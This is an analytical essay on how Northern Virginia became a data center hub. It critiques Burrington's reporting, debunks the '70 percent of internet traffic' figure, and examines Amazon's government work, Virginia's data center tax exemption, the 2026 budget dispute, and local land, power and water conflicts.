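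AOL and Equinix help explain how the industry moved from Tysons Corner to Loudoun. AOL moved its headquarters to Loudoun and laid a lot of fiber around it. TaoSecurity dates this to the early 1990s and NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’* to the late 1990s. Equinix, a company that rents out space where networks can connect, opened a data center nearby. The equipment at MAE-East, the exchange in Tysons Corner, could not keep up with growing traffic, and many of its members had moved to Equinix by the time it closed in 2009. The advantage of being near an exchange therefore kept the industry in the region, though not in Tysons Corner.

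Government demand has probably mattered more to the cluster's growth than to its origin. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How your cloud data ended up in one Virginia county*, Loudoun's economic development director, Buddy Rizer, calls the federal government the "world's largest customer." Rizer's job is to promote the county, and agencies don't have to report which cloud company they use, so the size of this demand is hard to check. COPT Defense Properties, a landlord with every reason to advertise government demand, instead explains its Northern Virginia data centers in its 2025 *Form 10-K* by the region's position on the East Coast, its fiber and its utilities. The company cites closeness to defense agencies only for its offices.

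### The 70 percent figure

Burrington ends her history by claiming that up to 70 percent of the world's internet traffic travels through the region, a figure that Loudoun's economic-development board "cheerfully notes" in its marketing. Nextgov's reprint, which put the figure in its headline, was the version that reached the mailing list. Patrick Gilmore, a network engineer, wrote that Burrington "lost all credibility before I got past the first sentence."

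Curran replied that editors often write sensational headlines, sometimes over the reporter's objections. Woodcock joked that up to 70 percent of traffic also ran through a colleague's house, since "up to" only gives a range. Gilmore answered that the figure was in the text as well. He conceded that Burrington had attributed it to the county's marketing, but complained that she had uncritically repeated a number from a source with clear reasons to exaggerate. In the next sentence she had even written that an "unfathomable amount" of that traffic came from AWS. Gilmore called the article "essentially a long-form ad for AWS."

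He was right about the number. "Cheerfully" suggests that Burrington had doubts, but most readers would still believe it. The defense that she attributed the figure also fails for the 2014 essay, where she gives it as an estimate and names no source. Her reporting would be a strange ad, since she calls US-East the most fragile part of AWS and criticizes Amazon for hiding its energy use.

Blum, who had defended the series on the list, thought Gilmore's complaint should be directed at the county's marketers, Equinix and AWS, who all gained from the statistic. Blum thought the larger problem was how hard it was to find facts about the region's data centers. That difficulty explains why Burrington had no better number, but not why she needed to print this one.

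The best test came three years later. Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World’s Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, used data from TeleGeography, a telecommunications research company, on the capacity of the links between networks. The Washington area had about 9 percent of the United States' international internet capacity, and 23 percent of the world's international capacity connected to the United States. Multiplying them gives the area's share of the world total:

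0.09 × 0.23 ≈ 0.02, or about 2 percent

The region's share of all traffic is probably well above 2 percent. That figure measures the capacity of links that cross borders, not the traffic they carry. It leaves out domestic traffic, such as a film streamed from a server in Ashburn to someone in Ohio, and serving Americans is a large part of what the region does.

Stronge also counted cloud availability zones. Northern Virginia had 30 to 40 percent of those in the United States, which had about 30 percent of the world's. That is 9 to 12 percent of the world total, although zones vary in size. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the research arm of Virginia's legislature, measured data centers by the electric power they can use and put the region at 13 percent of world capacity, according to Cardinal News. Power capacity doesn't measure traffic either, but all of these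 figures are far below 70 percent.

In 2025 Stronge told Cardinal News that the case against the 70 percent figure had become stronger. The United States' share of international bandwidth in use had fallen from 30 percent in 2019 to 25 percent in 2024. (These shares count bandwidth in use, so they aren't comparable with the 23 percent above.) Miami, New York and Los Angeles all had more international circuits than Washington. JLARC had deliberately left the 70 percent figure out of its report, and the state agency that published the figure didn't know where it came from.

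The figure may be left over from the 1990s, when Stronge thinks it could have been true. But even accounts of MAE-East's peak years give a lower share. The Center for Land Use Interpretation repeats a claim that about half of internet traffic went through MAE-East in the early 1990s. The Lexington Institute gives the same share for commercial traffic, which it says ran through equipment in a parking garage.

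A 2024 comparison by the real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield ranked Northern Virginia first in data-center capacity, with 4,140 megawatts, more than twice as much as second-place Beijing.

### Amazon's work for the agencies

The cluster grew up around networks, but intelligence work may still go on in it. In 2013 Amazon won a $600 million contract to provide cloud computing to the CIA. Two months before news of the contract came out, COPT had announced that it was buying land in Ashburn for a data center, with Amazon as the main tenant. The timing looked suggestive, but Burrington reasoned in 2014 that the Ashburn site was unlikely to be part of the deal, because the CIA's cloud would run inside the agency's existing data centers. In 2016 she again called the two "probably unrelated".

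Her other evidence came from job advertisements. Amazon required technicians in Ashburn to obtain a top-secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence, but its advertisements for the same job in other cities did not. This is good evidence that Amazon staff based in Ashburn did classified work, but it doesn't show which building they did it in, because they could drive to a government site.

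Burrington guessed that COPT's building might be for GovCloud, the AWS service that meets US government compliance rules. She was probably wrong, because GovCloud's only region at the time, which AWS had opened in 2011, was on the other side of the country. AWS opened a second in 2018, which Homeland Security Today places in Ohio. AWS's GovCloud FAQ gives the locations only as the "Eastern and Northwestern parts" of the United States.

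The guess that Amazon took COPT's Ashburn site relied on COPT's experience in building to the Defense Department's security standards. But COPT's 2025 filing describes its data centers as "shells", for which COPT supplies the land, the core building and basic power, and the tenant pays for the rest, including the fiber and the critical power systems. A company could want such a shell to serve any kind of customer. That description names no tenants, so it doesn't confirm that Amazon took the site. Burrington blamed Securities and Exchange Commission rules for COPT's silence about its tenant, but those rules don't forbid a landlord to name one. A confidentiality clause in the lease is a more likely reason.

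Much better evidence was available by the time the 2016 essay came out. Sverdlik (2015), in *Amazon Plans Virginia Data Center to Serve Federal Clients*, reported that Vadata was planning a data center at the Warrenton Training Center, a classified government communications complex in Virginia that serves the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Department. Vadata had been there for two years and had spent $26.4 million. It expected to spend up to $200 million more, and a local official understood that the federal government would be the only customer. The plan became public because Vadata applied to the county for a tax break, the sort of paperwork Burrington was searching for.

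Burrington doesn't mention Warrenton. She may have finished writing before the news appeared in November 2015, since she refers to that January's fire in Ashburn as "earlier this year". Warrenton would have suited her argument well. In this one case, Amazon did choose a place because the intelligence agencies were there, and the Cold War had brought them there. The complex dates from 1951 and reportedly has at least one bunker for officials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon is setting up shop in a classified U.S. intel facility* (2015). The new data center was to run separately from Amazon's public cloud.

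It is harder to tell whether the CIA contract extended to Haymarket, one of the towns where Burrington found a Vadata address. NOTUS states that Amazon built its campus there as part of the contract, but gives no source. Burrington believed in 2014 that the contract covered only the CIA's own data centers. A project of that size could have included both, but an unsourced sentence written more than a decade later isn't enough to establish that it did.

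Amazon's government business has since grown to many times the size of the 2013 contract. AWS now has separate regions for secret and top-secret data, as well as GovCloud. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for all three, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is almost a third of the capacity Cushman & Wakefield counted in all of Northern Virginia. Construction was due to start in 2026, but MeriTalk noted that Amazon did not say where.

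## Land, power, tax breaks and jobs in Loudoun County since 2014

Burrington's 2016 essay mentions tax only in passing. In the Defense One text, she describes finding municipal records of "tax arrangements made specifically for AWS" while looking for Vadata. Those records don't necessarily show that Amazon got special terms, because every company that wants Virginia's general tax break for data centers signs its own agreement with the state. Burrington doesn't say which documents she saw.

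The 2014 essay in Waging Nonviolence cites a brochure that advertised Loudoun's industrial power rates as 28 percent below the national average, and it describes Virginia's tax exemption for "computer equipment, chillers, and backup generators". Another brochure, for the Ashburn land where COPT was building, listed three nearby substations, a transmission line and reclaimed water (treated wastewater) for cooling. The county already had 5.2 million square feet of data centers.

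Burrington doubted that this growth would benefit the general public and called the belief that it would a "strange faith". But she also wrote that data centers had added to the tax base, and in the same sentence noted that Loudoun had the highest median income of any sizable American county, $118,934 in 2012. Data center wages can't explain that income, though a reader could conclude from her sentence that data centers had made the residents rich. Even in fiscal 2025, the companies with tax agreements directly employed only 9,395 people in all of Virginia.

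### The Ashburn example

COPT paid $14 million for its 34 acres in Ashburn. Burrington cites an estimate that the project would bring $300 million in investment and 45 jobs.

$14 million ÷ 34 acres ≈ $412,000 an acre

$300 million ÷ 45 jobs ≈ $6.7 million a job

The second figure is easy to misread. It is the private investment for each job, and taxpayers did not pay it. The public cost is the tax that the state doesn't collect, which is far smaller. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, about 68 percent of what data-center companies invested in Virginia was exempt, and the exemption saved them about 5.9 percent of the price. If the Ashburn project had the same mix:

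$300 million × 0.68 × 0.059 ≈ $12 million, or about $270,000 a job

This is only a rough guide. COPT builds shells, so the $300 million may leave out the tenant's servers, and the tenant would save tax again each time it replaced them.

The estimate of 45 jobs was realistic. *Powerless*, an undergraduate thesis about Loudoun (de Villa Bourke, 2026), cites JLARC's finding that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one worker for every 650 square feet, so a warehouse of the same size would employ about 385 people. The thesis also gives a much lower national average of 10 workers per facility, half the 2015 level, but that figure covers a broad category of data-processing businesses.

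### How the exemption works

Qualifying data-center operators and their tenants pay no Virginia sales tax or use tax (which applies to goods bought elsewhere but used in the state) on servers, routers, chillers, backup generators and the software that makes the equipment work. They still pay tax on software sold separately and on general building improvements. To qualify, an operator must sign an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership that sets a minimum investment and number of new jobs. The usual minimums are $150 million and 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The Ashburn project's 45 jobs would not have been enough on their own, though Amazon may have been able to count workers at its other sites.

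The exemption also covers replacement equipment. Companies have typically replaced their servers about every five years, so the state keeps losing sales tax revenue long after a data center opens. The county collects property tax on the building and the equipment. It also loses a little revenue from the exemption, because part of the sales tax is local, but most of the loss falls on the state.

The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives these totals for the whole state:

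| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | $32.0 billion | $48.6 billion |
| Exempt equipment and software | $21.7 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Tax saved | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| New jobs | 1,197 | 1,610 |
| Total direct jobs | 7,955 | 9,395 |

The companies reported these figures, and the state did not independently check them. In fiscal 2025 the companies saved about $207,000 in tax for each direct job, well above the average salary of nearly $120,000 for new jobs. The figure falls to about $62,000 when it includes the jobs that the state estimates the industry supports elsewhere.

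### Whether it pays for itself

Two state bodies have published very different estimates of the return on the data center tax exemption. The economic development agency, whose model the Department of Taxation used, estimates that each dollar of exemption brings in about $1.70 of state and local tax over five years. JLARC's November 2026 review puts the return at 22 cents. According to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026), JLARC estimated that the exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, while the state collected $179.4 million a year in taxes on the business it had attracted.

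Much of the gap comes from local taxes, which JLARC left out. The development agency estimates that for each dollar the state gives up, it gets back 53 cents, and cities and counties collect $1.12. So even the agency that promotes the exemption expects the state to lose money on it. Its figure for the state is probably higher than JLARC's in part because its model counts every existing job as saved by the exemption.

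The agency's conclusion that Virginia as a whole comes out ahead also depends on how much investment would have come anyway. Those companies would have paid sales tax as well as property tax. The agency assumes that they account for 10 percent of the investment, following a JLARC estimate from 2019. For investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025, its figures give:

Net revenue with the exemption: $5.35 billion − $3.23 billion ≈ $2.1 billion

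Net revenue without it: share that would have come anyway × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion)

If 10 percent of the investment would have come anyway, Virginia would collect only about $0.9 billion without the exemption, so the exemption leaves it nearly $1.3 billion better off. The exemption breaks even if that share is about 25 percent. Above that, it costs state and local governments more than it brings in.

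The estimate of 10 percent is plausible for a company choosing between similar sites, because most states exempt data-center equipment. But Burrington's history suggests that the share is higher in Northern Virginia, where the fiber and exchanges are hard to copy. Amazon started its cloud business there in 2006, and the exemption dates from 2010, according to the Commonwealth Institute, which criticizes it. The exemption therefore didn't bring AWS to Virginia, though it may have kept some later buildings from going to other states. It probably matters more for data centers that train AI models, which have less need to be near users.

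The National Taxpayers Union argues that the exemption isn't a subsidy, because states ordinarily exempt business equipment from sales tax. They have good reason to, since a company that pays tax on its equipment is likely to pass the cost on in its prices, and customers may then pay sales tax on top of it. But that reasoning supports exempting every company's computers, and Virginia's rule leaves out businesses that can't meet the minimums. Only 59 companies used the exemption in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

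The Commonwealth Institute says the cost of the tax exemption has grown to 900 times the original estimate of $2.1 million a year, though this overstates the loss because Virginia would not have collected tax from data centers that went elsewhere. The exemption now makes up most of what the state spends on attracting business. JLARC put it at 53 percent of incentive spending for the decade to fiscal 2024. In the November 2026 review, five years of the exemption made up 60 percent of a decade's incentive spending.

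The best argument for the exemption is local revenue. Loudoun collects about $576 million a year from data centers, roughly a third of its property-tax income, according to Miller and Rearden's Avery Review essay *Territorial Protocols*. Without that money, the county would have to raise other taxes, such as those on homes, or spend less. Data centers also have few workers, so they add few children to the county's schools. However, people in parts of Virginia without data centers share the burden of the state's lost tax revenue and get none of the property tax. Loudoun's revenue could also drop if companies stopped replacing their servers, which lose value quickly.

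The argument that data centers create jobs depends mostly on construction. JLARC's 2024 study estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, many times the number of people who work in the buildings. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reports that JLARC's latest review of the tax exemption found 29 jobs and a $6 million boost to the economy for each $1 million of tax forgone. De Villa Bourke writes that most of the economic value comes during construction. Construction jobs last only while companies keep building, which they have done in Loudoun for well over a decade.

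### The 2026 budget fight

A dispute over the exemption delayed Virginia's budget for months in 2026. The state Senate's finance committee approved a budget that would end the exemption the following January, and the industry warned that this could halt investment, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) reported that the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions. The regular session ended without a budget.

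In June, the Democratic leaders of the two chambers' money committees agreed to keep the exemption and add a capped tax on data centers' electricity use, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). It is the first statewide tax of its kind in the United States (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The legislature approved the governor's budget amendments at the end of the month. The new tax recovers some of the revenue the state gives up and gives companies a reason to use less power, but the cap weakens that incentive because any use above it is untaxed.

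The compromise also gave a joint subcommittee until December 15, 2026, to study the exemption and recommend changes. WTVR (2026) reported that its members elected Delegate Luke Torian as chair and Senator Louise Lucas as vice-chair in August. Lucas wants to end the exemption early, and Torian opposes that. Their positions fit where the tax money goes. Torian represents Prince William County, which includes Haymarket, one of the towns where Burrington found a Vadata address. Lucas represents Portsmouth, in southeastern Virginia, far from the main cluster of data centers.

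In June, before the deal, Clean Virginia (2026), a campaign group, criticized a House budget proposal for leaving reform to a study commission due to report in November, even though JLARC had already examined the industry in 2024. The group claims that 67 percent of Virginians support ending "special tax breaks for Big Tech data centers". If the pollsters used that phrase, fewer people might have agreed with a more neutral question.

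### Land and neighbors

De Villa Bourke counts 200 operating data centers in Loudoun. If each were 250,000 square feet, the typical size according to JLARC, they would total about 50 million square feet, nearly ten times the figure in Burrington's 2014 essay. The real total may be lower, since older buildings tend to be smaller.

Burrington reported that the boom had opponents. Her example was a 2005 proposal for the rural west of the county to secede over zoning changes that would have allowed more development. The example is weak because the dispute came before most of the data centers, and she doesn't connect it to them.

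Miller and Rearden studied a conflict over an AWS data center campus in Aldie, less than 100 feet from Loudoun Meadows, a subdivision completed in 2015. In 2018 a developer began tearing up trees and paving for the campus without permission from the homeowners' association. One family living 600 feet from Amazon's buildings spent more than $17,000 on soundproof windows and white-noise machines. These didn't solve the problem, and the family moved into the basement to escape the noise.

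Residents had few chances to object beforehand. Until recently, Loudoun approved most data centers "by right", so a company whose land was already zoned for them needed no public hearing or county board vote. In 2014 Burrington drew attention to the ordinary local officials who helped the industry grow, but under this system elected officials often did not decide on individual buildings.

Requiring a public hearing can give opponents grounds to challenge a data center project in court. In 2014 Burrington stopped at the Manassas battlefield, in Prince William County. Developers later proposed the Digital Gateway nearby, with 37 data centers covering 22 million square feet. Residents and a battlefield preservation group sued, and the Virginia Court of Appeals found the rezoning void because officials had not properly notified the public of a December 2023 hearing. If the project had been allowed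 by right, there would have been no hearing to challenge.

Miller and Rearden's essay, like Burrington's reporting, describes unmarked buildings that resemble warehouses, fiber along the old railroad, and suburbs shaped by the Cold War. They don't cite her, and they rely mainly on Andrew Friedman's book *Covert Capital* for the history. They also repeat the discredited traffic statistic, giving it as "over 70 percent". Their political argument goes further than hers, since they call data centers "war machines". They support this with Amazon's contracts with the Israeli government and its services for US agencies, but offer no evidence that the Aldie campus does any military work.

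### Power, water and AI

The 2014 brochures advertised cheap power and reclaimed water, and both have since drawn complaints. De Villa Bourke writes that data centers have raised household electricity bills in two ways. The local utility asked for a large increase in revenue to pay for new infrastructure, and households share that cost if regulators let the utility spread it across all its customers. Prices also rose in the wholesale market run by PJM, the regional grid operator. Data centers and households draw on the same regional supply, so higher demand raises the price for both. The thesis doesn't separate these costs from other causes of higher bills, such as fuel prices.

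Loudoun Water also raised its rates because of strain on the recycled-water system. Saving water can mean using more electricity. Evaporative chillers need relatively little power but a lot of water, while systems that pipe liquid directly to the chips need less water.

AI probably accounts for much of the recent acceleration, though the state doesn't separate it from ordinary cloud computing in its figures. Companies using the exemption invested $37 billion in Virginia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and more than $80 billion in the next two years. Spending on exempt equipment rose 53 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while direct jobs rose only 18 percent, as one would expect if companies were filling their buildings with more expensive AI chips. Companies invested an average of about $29 million for each new job over those two years, more than four times the Ashburn figure, although some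 of the money went to replacing equipment in older buildings. Loudoun already had 5.2 million square feet of data centers by 2014, so AI can't explain how the cluster began.

De Villa Bourke warns that some proposed data centers are speculative, and that if demand falls short, other customers could have to pay for unneeded power lines and power plants. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposes the Digital Gateway, estimated that the project alone would use three to six gigawatts, about as much as all the data centers now operating in Northern Virginia.

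It is still hard to tell how much of this demand is Amazon's. Burrington cited Greenpeace's complaint about the company's secrecy on energy, and added that Amazon had recently pledged to move entirely to renewable power. Neither that pledge nor the efficiency ratios Amazon now publishes for Virginia show how much power it uses. De Villa Bourke had planned to measure the effect of the largest companies' data centers on Loudoun, but gave up because data for individual sites weren't available.

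State law also keeps part of the tax record private. The development agency may publish each operator's job creation and a range for its investment, but the biennial report can't include information that would identify a company, so it doesn't show how much tax Amazon saves. The legislature has told the subcommittee to review data that the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, receives on electricity agreements, water use and generators. Those data could show the whole industry's demand more clearly, even if they don't include a total for Amazon.
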